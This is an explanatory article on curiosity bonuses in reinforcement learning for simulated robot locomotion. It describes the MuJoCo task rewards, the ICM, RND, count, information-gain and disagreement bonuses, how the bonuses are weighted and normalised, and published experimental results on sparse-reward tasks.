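# Curiosity bonuses in robot locomotion learning: faster training or a distorted objective

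## Training simulated robots to move by reward

A curiosity bonus is an extra reward that a learning agent computes for itself when it meets something new or hard to predict. Researchers add it to the ordinary reward when they train robots, mostly simulated ones, to run, hop or walk. They hope that rewarding unfamiliar movements will help the robot find a good gait sooner. One worry is that the bonus changes the objective the designer specified, so the robot may become good at the wrong thing. Others argue that a bonus of the right form can guide learning without changing which behaviour is best. Which view is right depends a good deal on how the robots learn and what the standard tasks reward.

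### States, actions and returns

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of the company's Spinning Up course, sets out the usual vocabulary. At each time step the world is in some state s, which for a robot means things like joint angles and velocities. The agent picks an action a, here a list of torques for the joints. The environment moves to a new state and pays a reward r, a single number. The rule that turns states into actions is the policy, π, and in modern work it is a neural network whose weights change during training. (Strictly, the policy works from an observation, which may leave out part of the state.)

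The agent's job is to maximise the return, meaning the reward summed over a whole run, or episode. Most algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return becomes

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Stanford's *RL Basics* gives a rule of thumb that an agent with discount factor γ effectively looks about 1/(1−γ) steps ahead. With the common choice γ = 0.99, that is 100 steps, and a reward at that distance is still weighted at about 37% of its full value. Standard algorithms used to score badly on Swimmer, one of the simplest locomotion tasks, because the discount factor was badly tuned. A poor gait alone is therefore not evidence of poor exploration.

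A value function V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s onwards if it keeps to its current policy. The value of a state equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. A high reward in one state therefore also raises the value of the states that lead to it, and this includes rewards the agent generates itself, such as a curiosity bonus. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average action in the same state. The two main algorithms discussed below both rely on estimates of this kind.

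### The MuJoCo tasks

MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact) is a physics simulator, and a handful of its robots have been the field's common benchmark since 2016. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the tasks as part of its Gymnasium software, lists eleven. Six involve moving a body from one place to another: *Half Cheetah*, *Hopper*, *Walker2D*, *Swimmer*, *Ant* and *Humanoid*. The table gives the default settings of the current version, where v is forward speed and ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared torques.

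| Task | Body | Numbers sensed | Torques | Reward per step | Episode ends early if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | flat two-legged runner | 17 | 6 | v − 0.1‖a‖² | never |
| Hopper | one leg, flat | 11 | 3 | 1 + v − 0.001‖a‖² | torso drops to 0.7 or tilts past 0.2 radians |
| Walker2d | two legs, flat | 17 | 6 | 1 + v − 0.001‖a‖² | torso height leaves 0.8–2.0 or tilt passes 1 radian |
| Swimmer | three-link chain in fluid | 8 | 2 | v − 0.0001‖a‖² | never |
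| Ant | four legs, 3D | 105 | 8 | 1 + v − 0.5‖a‖² − contact cost | torso height leaves 0.2–1.0 |
| Humanoid | human-like, 3D | 348 | 17 | 5 + 1.25v − 0.1‖a‖² − contact cost | torso height leaves 1.0–2.0 |

Every robot senses the positions and velocities of its own parts. Ant and Humanoid each also receive 78 numbers for contact forces, and 130 of Humanoid's 348 numbers describe the masses and inertias of its body parts. By default, no robot can sense how far along the track it is. An episode lasts 1,000 steps unless it ends early.

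The reward has up to three main terms. The first is for forward speed, which is the goal of the task. The control cost discourages violent torques. The constant at the front of the formula, which the documentation calls the healthy reward, is added for each step on which the robot stays within its height and tilt limits. Four of the six tasks end when the robot leaves those limits, usually because it has fallen. A fall has no explicit penalty, but the robot loses all the reward it would have earned in the remaining steps, because a finished episode has a value of zero from then on.

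The balance between these terms differs greatly from task to task. On Humanoid, standing upright for a full episode earns about 5,000. A Humanoid that runs at 4 metres per second earns twice as much per step, but if it falls halfway through the episode, its total is about the same. On Ant, the control cost is high. Torques drawn uniformly at random from the allowed range incur an average penalty of about 1.33 per step, more than the 1 that the robot gets for staying healthy, so an Ant gets more reward by keeping still than by thrashing about. On Hopper, the control cost can never exceed 0.003 per step, so it hardly matters.

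These tasks provide limited evidence about robots. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, the post that announced the current version, acknowledges that the robot models date from around 2012 and are not realistic. It says that the best current algorithms can solve even the hardest tasks, which leaves newer methods less room to improve the final score than there was in 2016. The task rewards have also changed slightly over the years, so scores from papers that used different versions do not measure quite the same thing. Before version 5, the software gave the healthy reward even on steps when the robot was unhealthy. With default settings a fall ends the episode, so the error added only one step's healthy reward per fall, yet the maintainers report faster learning after the fix.

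### Exploring by random noise

An agent can learn that a movement brings high reward only by trying it. The two algorithms most used in this literature both make the policy random so that the agent tries different movements.

Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, comes from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. It runs the current policy for a batch of steps, estimates the advantage of each action taken, and then adjusts the network so that actions with a positive advantage become more probable and actions with a negative one less so. A clipping rule keeps each update small: once the new policy makes a good action more than, say, 1.2 times as probable as the old one did, pushing it further brings no gain. The network's output is an average action μ(s), and the torques actually applied are

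a = μ(s) + σz

where z is fresh random noise from a bell curve at every step and for every joint, and σ sets its width. In OpenAI's version of PPO, σ is a set of learned numbers that do not depend on the state.

Soft actor-critic (SAC) also draws its actions from a bell curve, but its network predicts the curve's width from the observation, as described in the documentation of DI-engine, an open-source library of these algorithms. A more fundamental difference is that SAC maximises the reward plus a term αH at each step, where H is the entropy of the policy (a measure of how random its actions are) and α, the temperature, sets how heavily entropy is weighted. According to OpenAI's *Soft Actor-Critic* page, the extra randomness can speed up later learning and keep the policy from settling too early on a bad solution.

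The noise in both cases is equally likely to push a joint in either direction, and it does not depend on what the robot has already tried. It is therefore very unlikely to produce a new coordinated stride. HalfCheetah, for example, has six joints, so the chance that the noise pushes all six in one particular pattern of directions is 1 in 64 on a given step, and about 1 in 10¹⁸ for ten steps in a row, which is half a second of simulated time.

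The algorithm averages over thousands of small random deviations and keeps whatever earned slightly more reward than expected. It can usually reach a good gait this way, provided that each small step is itself an improvement. It can get stuck when the way to a better gait leads through a worse one. Suppose a Walker2d has learned to shuffle forward with the same leg always in front. Alternating strides would be faster, but a half-learned attempt to swing the back leg through trips the robot, which ends the episode and forfeits the rest of the reward. Small deviations from the shuffle all earn less reward, so the algorithm keeps the shuffle, which is a local optimum. Standing still on Ant could well be another, given the arithmetic above.

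According to OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization* page, a PPO policy typically becomes less random over training because the updates favour rewards already found, and this can leave it stuck. Adding more noise can help, but a robot that shakes too much cannot hold a steady gait. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) ran into both problems in *Proximal Policy Optimization via Enhanced Exploration Efficiency* when they varied the noise width σ on HalfCheetah and Swimmer. A curiosity bonus is meant to avoid this trade-off by rewarding the robot for particular places or movements it does not yet know well, instead of increasing the noise in all directions.

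### Dense reward, sparse reward and what counts as better

All six tasks give a dense reward, meaning that the robot receives feedback on how well it is doing at almost every step. A sparse reward arrives rarely. A robot that gets 1 for reaching a marked spot and 0 at all other times has a sparse reward, as does a player of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the Atari game that Zhang and colleagues give as their example. Under a sparse reward, a random policy may never receive any reward, which leaves no basis for preferring one gait to another. A dense reward always gives the policy a way to improve its score, but may lead it toward the wrong behavior. An argument for curiosity under sparse rewards therefore doesn't automatically apply to dense ones.

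A claim that a method "learns better" can refer to sample efficiency or to computing time. Sample efficiency is the amount of interaction with the environment that an agent needs to reach a given task return. A method with extra networks to train can need fewer steps and still take more time overall. This trade-off is reasonable on a physical robot, which wears out, but less clearly so in a fast simulator.

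Stability has two meanings, and papers shift between them. One is a small spread in results between training runs. Every run starts from random network weights and draws its own noise, so the same code with the same settings can produce a robot that runs well in one run and one that barely moves in another. The other meaning is tolerance of changed settings, so that the method still works when someone alters σ or applies it to a new robot. A method might give nearly identical results in every run at its tuned σ but fail at a nearby value, so a narrow band around a learning curve is evidence only about the spread between runs.

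### What the designer wants and what the agent trains on

The dispute over curiosity bonuses is easier to follow if the intended objective, the task reward and the combined reward are kept separate. The intended objective is the behaviour the designer wants, such as "run like an animal". The task reward, which many papers call the extrinsic reward, is the formula that stands in for that objective. When a bonus is added, the agent trains on the combined reward, which is the task reward plus the bonus multiplied by a weight β.

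In *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) train a policy on a weighted sum of extrinsic (task) and intrinsic reward, but measure its success by the extrinsic reward alone. The intrinsic reward serves only to steer how the policy changes. They argue that real agents have limited data, memory and computing power, and will not find the theoretically best policy anyway. A reward that changes which policy is best in theory may therefore still lead such an agent to a better one in practice. This supports using bonuses, provided the task return is checked afterwards.

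The training objective can differ from the task reward even without a curiosity bonus. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), which introduced the SAC algorithm, states that its entropy term changes the objective, though the temperature, α, can be used to recover the original. The size of the reward matters in SAC in a way that it doesn't in ordinary reinforcement learning, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving α. A bonus that makes rewards larger can thus make a SAC agent less random unless the temperature is adjusted to compensate. Discounting adds another small difference, since agents often learn from discounted estimates while papers report the undiscounted total.

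Even without a curiosity bonus, the task reward can miss the intended objective, as it does in HalfCheetah. The documentation describes the goal as making the cheetah run forward as fast as possible. The reward increases with forward speed and decreases with torque. The Farama Foundation's *mo halfcheetah*, a variant that reports these two terms separately, recovers the standard reward by adding them with weights 1.0 and 0.1. No term concerns posture, and the episode never ends on a fall. So a HalfCheetah that flips onto its back and thrashes forward at 5 metres per second earns exactly as much as one that runs on its feet at that speed with the same effort. The reward therefore differs slightly from the goal of running, although the formula doesn't show how often trained agents end up on their backs.

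That makes any bonus harder to score. Suppose one helped a HalfCheetah discover that sliding on its back is faster than running. Its task return would rise, an improvement by Zheng and colleagues' measure, but its designer would still not have a robot that runs.

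## How a curiosity bonus is computed and added to the task reward

Curiosity bonuses are older than deep learning. Jürgen Schmidhuber published two versions in 1991. In *A Possibility for Implementing Curiosity and Boredom in Model-Building Neural Controllers*, the agent trains a model to predict what comes next and is rewarded when the model is wrong. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* instead rewards the agent when the model is improving. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, by Burda, Edwards and colleagues, uses this distinction to classify many newer methods.

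Early work dealt mainly with small problems with a finite number of states, as Achiam and Sastry (2017) note in *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Deep networks made it practical to fit a predictive model to a robot with dozens of sensors. Stadie, Levine and Abbeel used such a model's prediction error as a bonus in 2015, and the other bonuses described here followed within about four years.

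### Prediction error and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module

A forward model is a network f that takes the current state s and action a and predicts the next state s′. The agent trains it on its own experience while it learns to move. The bonus, b, is the model's error:

b = ½‖f(s, a) − s′‖²

where ‖·‖² means the sum of the squared differences. Suppose a robot's state consists of two numbers. The model predicts (1.0, 0.2) and the robot actually reaches (1.3, −0.2). The differences are 0.3 and −0.4, their squares add up to 0.25, and half of that is a bonus of 0.125. After more practice the model might predict (1.2, −0.1) for the same movement. The bonus is then only 0.01, and the robot has less reason to repeat it.

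The bonus is meant to measure lack of experience, but a model's predictions can be wrong for other reasons. Burda and colleagues list four sources of error: too little data, randomness in the outcome, a model that is too simple or lacks information, and training that fails to find the best fit. Only a shortage of data is a good reason to explore. Randomness causes the noisy-TV problem, in which the agent receives a bonus for an unpredictable event no matter how often it sees it. The MuJoCo simulator is deterministic, so on the standard tasks the limits of the model probably matter more than randomness. For example, velocities change abruptly when a foot strikes the ground, which may be hard for a smooth network to fit however often it happens.

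A refinement is to let the model predict a bell curve for each number in the state, with a mean μ and a width σ. Achiam and Sastry use the surprisal of the outcome as the bonus, b = −log p(s′ | s, a), which works out as

b = Σ [(s′ᵢ − μᵢ)² / 2σᵢ² + log σᵢ] + constant

If every σ is 1, surprisal equals half the squared error plus a constant. Otherwise, an error in a quantity counts for less when the model assigns that quantity a larger σ. Surprisal can also be negative, which matters when episodes can end early.

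Predicting every sensor reading is a poor idea when the sensor is a camera. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. No model will predict each leaf's pixels, so the error stays high, although the leaves have nothing to do with the agent. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) makes its predictions about learned features instead:

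1. An encoder network φ turns the states s and s′ into feature vectors φ(s) and φ(s′).
2. An inverse model looks at both feature vectors and guesses which action led from one to the other. Its errors train the encoder.
3. A forward model predicts φ(s′) from φ(s) and the action.
4. The bonus is (η/2)‖predicted φ(s′) − actual φ(s′)‖², where η is a scaling factor.

Representing leaves doesn't lower the encoder's training loss, because leaves don't help predict the action. If the numbers in the worked example above are features instead of raw readings, the example also shows an ICM bonus with η = 1.

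ICM has less to filter out in the standard locomotion tasks, where almost everything the robot senses is its own body. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that inverse-model features may omit things that matter but that the agent cannot immediately affect. The features also keep changing while the encoder trains. When the study trained agents on the bonus alone, inverse-model features gave a higher game score than features from a fixed random network in just 55% of the Atari games.

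### Random network distillation

Random network distillation (RND) drops the forward model altogether. Burda and colleagues start with two networks that both take an observation and output a vector. The target network f has random weights that never change. The predictor network f̂ trains on the states the agent visits, and tries to reproduce the target's output. The bonus is how far it misses:

b = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖²

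The target maps each state to a fixed, arbitrary output for the predictor to match, and the predictor tends to be accurate near states it has trained on. Because the target is deterministic and the predictor can be large enough to represent it, the method avoids errors from randomness and from an inadequate model.

One objection is that the predictor might learn to copy the target everywhere, in which case new states would earn no bonus. "Exploration by Random Network Distillation" tests this with images of handwritten digits. A predictor was trained on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit, then tested on unseen examples of that digit. Its error fell as the number of training examples rose, as a measure of novelty should. This suggests that ordinary training methods avoid the problem, though the test used only a toy task.

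RND measures how unfamiliar a state is, so a new combination of torques that leads to a familiar posture receives only a small bonus. It also can't reward the standard robots for reaching a new place on the track, because their default observations don't include their position along it. A HalfCheetah in a steady gait gets the same range of observations at 5 metres as at 50. Any bonus computed from these observations has the same limit. It rewards new postures, speeds and movements, which may or may not move the robot forward.

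### Counting visits

The most direct measure of novelty is a count. If the agent has visited a state n times, the bonus is

b = 1/√n

With a bonus of 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to a state, the bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.1 on the hundredth and 0.05 on the four-hundredth. The statistical reason for the square root is that the uncertainty in an average of n measurements also shrinks as 1/√n. Some methods use 1/n instead, which shrinks much faster. Over 100 visits to one state, the bonuses total about 18.6 with 1/√n and 5.2 with 1/n. *#Exploration* (Tang, Houthooft and colleagues, 2016) cites a theoretical result in favour of the square root. *VDSC* (2024) cites research in which learning was faster with 1/n, and describes the scaling as unresolved in deep reinforcement learning.

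A robot almost never returns to exactly the same joint angles and velocities, so nearly every visit count would be 1. Dividing each quantity into bins would make the table of counts too large. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016) calculate in *VIME* that ten bins for each of the 26 state and action numbers in their Walker2D task would need a table with 10²⁶ entries.

Tang and colleagues group similar states with a hash function called SimHash. It multiplies the state by a fixed random matrix with k rows and keeps only the signs of the k results, which form the state's code. Each sign shows which side of a random plane through the origin the state lies on, so states that point in nearly the same direction tend to get the same code. The agent then counts how often each code occurs.

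The value of k determines how finely the method distinguishes states. The paper's robot tasks used k = 32, which allows about 4.3 billion codes. At that setting, two states whose directions differ by 5 degrees share a code about 41% of the time, compared with about 16% at k = 64. New movements look familiar if k is too small, and everything looks new if it is too large. SimHash also ignores magnitude, so doubling every sensor reading leaves the code unchanged unless a preprocessing step prevents it.

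Suppose the movement in the worked example ends in a group of states that the robot has visited 100 times. The count bonus is then 0.1, and the forward model's prediction-error bonus is 0.125. These values are close only because of the units used. If the designer multiplied every state reading by 10, the prediction-error bonus would rise a hundredfold to 12.5, while the count bonus would stay at 0.1. The bonuses can also differ when a robot reaches a familiar posture in an unfamiliar way, which may earn it a large prediction-error bonus but a small count bonus.

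### Information gain and learning progress

Information gain is the amount that an observation changes the agent's beliefs. VIME, short for Variational Information Maximizing Exploration, computes it with a Bayesian neural network, which stores a bell curve for each weight instead of a single number. The curve's width represents how unsure the agent is about that weight. After a transition, the agent works out how the curves would shift and takes as its bonus

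b = KL(new beliefs ‖ old beliefs)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If one weight's mean moves by one standard deviation and its width stays the same, that weight contributes 0.5. A surprising outcome that teaches the model nothing contributes nothing.

Houthooft and colleagues can't compute the agent's updated beliefs exactly, so they approximate them with a single optimisation step per transition. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) provides a previously missing proof that information-gain bonuses converge to zero as the agent becomes certain about its environment. Prediction-error bonuses are not guaranteed to do so when outcomes are noisy. An approximate information-gain bonus may also depart from the theory if the approximation is poor.

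Learning progress aims at something similar with less machinery. The agent keeps an older copy of its forward model and checks how much better the current one explains what happened. Achiam and Sastry define the bonus as

b = log p_now(s′ | s, a) − log p_before(s′ | s, a)

where "before" means k training updates ago. In the worked example, if both models use a width of 1, the improvement from a half squared error of 0.125 to one of 0.01 pays 0.115. If the outcome were pure noise, both models would do equally badly on average and the bonus would be close to zero.

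A bonus based on the model's learning progress can disappear before the agent has learned the task. On MountainCar, a simple task in which a car must rock itself out of a valley, the model converged so quickly that the agent received bonuses of exactly zero and then had no incentive to explore.

### Disagreement between models

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, train several forward models at once, five in their experiments. Each starts from different random weights and learns from a different random sample of the agent's experience. The bonus is the variance of their predictions:

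b = average over i of ‖fᵢ(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²

where f̄ is the mean prediction. Suppose there are two models, predicting (1.0, 0.2) and (1.2, −0.2). Their mean is (1.1, 0), each is off by (0.1, 0.2), and the bonus is 0.05. Where the agent has plenty of data the models agree. Where the outcome is random, they all converge on the average outcome and agree about that too, whereas the error of a single model would stay high. The models can still agree and be wrong, which is why their starting weights and data need to differ.

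The formula does not include the state the robot actually reaches, so the agent can compute the bonus before it moves and directly calculate how a small change in the action would alter it. The agent can then improve its policy by following that gradient instead of by trial and error. The experiments used only short horizons, because predictions many steps ahead are hard to learn.

### What the bonuses cost

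| Bonus | Meant to measure | To train or store | Work per transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-model error | how poorly the agent predicts its own movement | one network | one pass through it |
| ICM | the same, for things linked to the agent's actions | encoder, inverse model, forward model | encode two states, then one prediction |
| RND | unfamiliarity of the state reached | one trained and one fixed network | one pass through each |
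| Hashed count | rarity of similar states | a table of counts | one matrix multiplication and a lookup |
| Information gain | change in beliefs about the dynamics | a Bayesian network | a separate gradient calculation |
| Learning progress | recent improvement in prediction | one network and an older copy | one pass through each |
| Disagreement | how unsettled the predictions are | several networks | one pass through each |

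Calculating gradients is the slow part, because standard software runs many forward passes in parallel but is inefficient at computing a separate gradient for each transition. Achiam and Sastry timed 15 training iterations of a HalfCheetah task on a laptop. Training took 1 minute 51 seconds without a bonus, 3 minutes 23 seconds with surprisal and 6 minutes 21 seconds with VIME. Surprisal nearly doubled the total time, and VIME added about three times as much computing time as surprisal did. These times are from 2017, and the ratios will differ on modern hardware.

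Ensembles also use more memory. *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports 26.47 million parameters for its disagreement ensemble, against 4.86 million for ICM's inverse and forward models together. Those networks process images. Models of a robot's joint readings can be much smaller, but an ensemble of them still needs several times the memory of a single model.

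### The combined reward

Whichever bonus the designer picks, the combined reward is

r = r_task + βb

Papers often write the bonus weight β as η, and the ICM paper uses β for something else. A HalfCheetah running at 2 metres per second with little effort earns a task reward of about 2 per step. With b = 0.125 and β = 0.1, the combined reward is 2.0125. With β = 10, it is 3.25, and more than a third of that comes from the bonus.

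The effect on behaviour depends on how the bonus differs between the available options. Suppose a steady gait earns a task reward of 2 and a bonus of 0.125 per step, while an unfamiliar gait earns a task reward of 1.5 and a bonus of 1.0. The steady gait has the higher combined reward if the bonus weight β is below about 0.57. Above that value, the other gait has the higher combined reward for as long as it stays unfamiliar. Adding the same bonus to every step would not change the comparison, provided episodes have a fixed length.

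A bonus weight chosen for one task can have little effect on another. Tang and colleagues set β = 0.01 on a sparse version of HalfCheetah that gives a reward of 1 only when the robot's body is more than 5 units forward. Until the robot gets that far, the bonus is its only reward, so even a tiny weight is enough for the bonus to determine what it learns. On the ordinary dense HalfCheetah, the same bonus could add at most 0.01 to a task reward of about 2.

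### Normalisation, decay and early endings

The raw bonus can be almost any size, so most methods rescale it. Burda and colleagues divide the RND bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of its discounted sum. They then weight the result by 1 and the task reward by 2, which is equivalent to β = 0.5 on the normalised bonus. They also normalise each sensor reading and clip it to between −5 and 5, because the fixed target network can't adapt to the scale of its inputs, and badly scaled inputs could make its output nearly the same for every state. For a robot whose sensors mix angles, velocities and forces, this also keeps the largest readings from outweighing the rest.

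Achiam and Sastry instead recompute the weight for every batch:

β = β₀ / max(1, |average bonus|)

If the average bonus is 20 and β₀ is 0.001, the weighted bonus averages 0.001. Once the average bonus falls below 1, the formula stops compensating for its size, and the weighted bonus can shrink toward zero.

Other kinds of normalisation can keep a curiosity bonus from fading as the agent learns. VIME divides each information gain by an average of the median gains from recent trajectories. If every gain halves, the divisor eventually halves too, and the agent receives the same bonus as before. Houthooft and colleagues argue that this does no harm, because the differences between transitions vanish once the model has learned everything. The agent then receives a roughly constant bonus per step, which favours no particular movement but rewards staying in the episode.

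On the four tasks where a fall ends the episode, a bonus that is positive at every step works like an increase in the healthy reward, regardless of what the robot discovers. A bonus that is negative on average makes an early fall more attractive. Achiam and Sastry guard against this by shifting the bonuses, in tasks where the agent can die, so that their average is not negative. *InDRiVE* (2025), a study of simulated driving that compares disagreement, ICM and RND on the same learned features, subtracts a running mean from its bonus before dividing by the standard deviation. Transitions less novel than the recent average therefore earn a negative bonus. Using that formula on Hopper could change how much the robot gains by staying upright.

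A designer can also reduce β on a schedule. Caron and colleagues write β as a weight that may decay with time. If β starts at 0.1 and halves every million steps, it is about 0.003 after five million. This guarantees that the agent ends up training on something close to the task reward, even if the bonus never fades. However, the schedule does not depend on what the robot has learned. If β falls too quickly, exploration stops before the robot has found a good gait, and if it falls too slowly, little training time remains to refine the gait on the task reward alone.

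### A moving target for the value function

The task reward is a fixed formula that gives the same state and action the same reward throughout training. A curiosity bonus, however, depends on the agent's entire history, so the value function has to estimate a quantity that changes during training.

Take a robot that repeats a familiar stride, with a count bonus of 0.1 at every step, a bonus weight of 1 and γ = 0.99. If the bonus stayed at 0.1, its contribution to the value of each state would be

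0.1 + 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.99² × 0.1 + … = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10

By the time the robot has visited those states 400 times, the bonus is 0.05 and the contribution is 5. If the value network still outputs 10, its estimate is too high. Every action in that stride then appears worse than expected, so the estimated advantages are too low, and the policy may move away from a good stride whose task reward has not changed. PPO implementations often subtract the average advantage across a batch, which removes the part of the error that all states share, but not the difference between familiar states, where the value estimate is too high, and new ones, where it may be too low.

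The value network's input is the current observation, which doesn't include how often the robot has visited that state. Because the bonus changes with repeated visits, the same posture can be worth 10 at one point in training and 5 at another, and nothing in the input shows which value applies. Algorithms such as SAC learn repeatedly from stored transitions, so the bonuses saved with those transitions also go out of date unless the agent recomputes them.

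Burda and colleagues identify two causes of drift in prediction-error bonuses. The forward model improves, which is unavoidable, and the learned features change during training, which a designer can prevent by using fixed features. They also normalise the bonus so that the value function can track it. Designers can also adjust how fast the bonus drifts. When the RND experiments were scaled from 32 to 128 parallel copies of a game, the predictor was trained on only a quarter of the experience. Otherwise it would have learned from four times as much data per update, and the bonus might have vanished before the policy could use it. How fast the predictor learns is therefore an implicit setting of the bonus, in addition to β.

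Another remedy is to estimate the two values separately. A return is a sum of rewards, so it splits exactly into a task part and a bonus part:

V(s) = V_task(s) + βV_bonus(s)

Burda and colleagues give their value network two outputs, one for each term, and combine the two advantages in the same way when they update the policy. The task estimate then has a fixed target even as the bonus changes. Separate outputs also allow different rules for the two rewards. In their method, losing a game cuts off future task reward but not future bonus, because the agent can keep discovering things in the next game. Under the same rule on Hopper, a fall would no longer cut off all later bonus, so the bonus would stop acting as an extra reward for staying upright.

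The benefit of separate estimates is less clear in practice than in theory. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, when both rewards were counted only up to the end of a game, two value outputs unexpectedly did slightly worse than one. Using different discount factors did help. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 for the task reward alone greatly improved the score, but also raising it for the bonus lowered the score.

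## The case that curiosity bonuses speed up learning

One argument for curiosity bonuses is that random noise explores inefficiently. Houthooft and colleagues compare exploration by noise to a random walk, which stays near its starting point and revisits familiar states. They cite a well-known toy problem, a chain of states, on which one common form of random exploration takes training time that grows exponentially with the number of states.

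A bonus for unfamiliar states can reduce the number of attempts an agent needs to reach a distant reward. Suppose a task is a chain of 20 steps with a reward at the end, and at each step the agent can choose between an action that moves it forward and one that sends it back to the start. An agent that picks at random gets through all 20 steps about once in 2²⁰ attempts, or roughly a million. Until then it receives no reward, so it learns nothing from its failures. With the bonus, an agent that happens to reach the fifth state is rewarded there, learns to repeat the moves that led to it, and then only has to stumble on the sixth. The number of attempts then grows roughly in proportion to the length of the chain, provided the agent learns each stretch before the bonus for it fades.

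A robot with a distant goal must coordinate several joints over many steps before any reward arrives, and random noise would almost never produce that sequence. *MaxInfoRL* (Sukhija, Coros and colleagues, 2024) argues that random exploration can also leave an agent stuck in a local optimum. Supporters therefore claim that a curiosity bonus should help an agent find distant rewards and also help it leave a poor gait for a better one. The early experiments mostly tested the first claim.

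### Sparse-reward tasks

Houthooft and colleagues tested VIME, their information-gain bonus, on three tasks they had altered to give reward only for success, and on SwimmerGather, whose reward was already sparse. Achiam and Sastry used the same four tasks a year later and added a sparse version of Swimmer.

| Task | Controls | What earns the reward |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 1 | the car escapes from a valley |
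| CartPoleSwingup | 1 | a pole on a cart swings up to within about 37° of vertical |
| HalfCheetah | 6 | the body is at least 5 units forward |
| Swimmer | 2 | the body is at least 2 units along the track, in either direction |
| SwimmerGather | 2 | the robot reaches "apples" while avoiding "bombs" |

Both groups trained their agents with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO that also keeps each policy update small. Houthooft and colleagues compared VIME with TRPO's ordinary Gaussian noise and with a bonus based on prediction error, and reported the median of ten random seeds for each method. On MountainCar, CartPoleSwingup and HalfCheetah, agents with VIME reached the goal in most cases. Agents with noise alone almost never did, and agents with the prediction-error bonus also did poorly.

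SwimmerGather is harder, because the robot has to learn to swim before it can collect anything. In an earlier benchmark, no algorithm had made progress on it by exploring with noise alone. With VIME, the robot learned coherent swimming movements before it received any task reward. Houthooft and colleagues call the resulting scores promising.

Achiam and Sastry also used ten runs per task. Without a bonus, the median and upper quartile of the task return were zero on all five tasks, so at any point in training at least seven of the ten runs had a return of zero. The surprisal bonus, which rewards outcomes to which the agent's forward model assigned a low probability, gave good results on every task. The learning progress bonus did well on CartPoleSwingup and HalfCheetah but not on the other tasks where they tried it.

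Surprisal had mixed results against VIME. It solved HalfCheetah sooner, but on CartPoleSwingup its agents got stuck in local optima more often and had a lower median score. On SwimmerGather, the medians were about the same after 1,000 iterations, or 50 million steps, and surprisal's scores varied more between runs. That difference means little because the VIME curve for that task came from only two seeds.

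The benefit extends to bonuses that don't use a forward model. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications*, a 2024 survey, reports that agents with Tang and colleagues' bonus, which is based on hashed visit counts, did worse than those with VIME on HalfCheetah, about equally well on MountainCar and better on SwimmerGather.

These results are good evidence that a bonus can make learning possible when the reward is sparse. They don't measure the speedup, because the baseline never succeeds and so gives no learning time to compare against. Achiam and Sastry's Atari experiments come closer to measuring it. In *BankHeist*, where ordinary TRPO also learned to play, agents with a surprisal bonus reached high scores 10% sooner, and agents with a learning progress bonus almost 20% sooner. In *Freeway*, six of ten runs found any reward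 without a bonus, compared with eight with learning progress and all ten with surprisal. In *Pong*, where noise alone provides enough exploration, the bonuses made no difference.

The robots in these experiments also had more sensor readings than today's standard versions, with 20 instead of 17 for HalfCheetah and 13 instead of 8 for Swimmer. If the extra readings included position along the track, which the current robots can't sense, the older robots had an advantage that would not carry over.

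### Surprise or mere disturbance

Perhaps any extra reward would have helped, just by pushing the agent out of its habits. Achiam and Sastry tested this by computing surprisal from a forward model whose random initial weights they never updated. The resulting bonus differed arbitrarily between movements, and the bonus for a given movement never changed with practice.

Agents with this almost random bonus solved MountainCar but failed on most of the other tasks. MountainCar may be an exception because an untrained model's predictions have little to do with the actual state, so its errors tend to be largest at extreme sensor readings. In MountainCar, those readings are high speeds and positions far up the slope, which the car needs to reach to escape. On the other tasks, the bonus seems to work only if the model learns, as the curiosity explanation predicts.

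The test also weakens some of the evidence for VIME. Houthooft and colleagues used MountainCar to show that agents with their bonus visited a wider range of states than agents with noise, and that a wide range of bonus weights worked. Since a bonus from an untrained model can also solve MountainCar, neither result is strong evidence of how VIME would behave on a robot with many joints. Houthooft and colleagues also ran a control on tasks with denser rewards, where adding random noise to the reward brought no improvement. This is a weaker test than using an untrained model, because pure noise has the same average for every movement and so gives the agent no consistent direction.

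The form of the bonus matters too. In Achiam and Sastry's experiments, agents with surprisal learned the harder control tasks faster than agents with a plain prediction-error bonus, and did not later forget them. Surprisal, unlike prediction error, uses the model's estimate of its own uncertainty, which seems to carry useful information about novelty. Success with one curiosity bonus is therefore weak evidence that another will work. It also matters who ran the comparisons, since both papers found plain prediction error inferior to the bonus their authors were proposing.

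Achiam and Sastry's threefold speedup over VIME measures only the computing time each bonus adds, not how much practice the robot needed.

### Agents trained on curiosity alone

Burda and colleagues went further in their large-scale study, training agents in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, with a prediction-error bonus as the only reward. They recorded the game score but did not use it in training. They also hid the ends of episodes from the agents, because knowing when an episode ends can reveal the task. In *Breakout*, for instance, a reward of 1 for every step survived is enough to produce a high score without any curiosity bonus.

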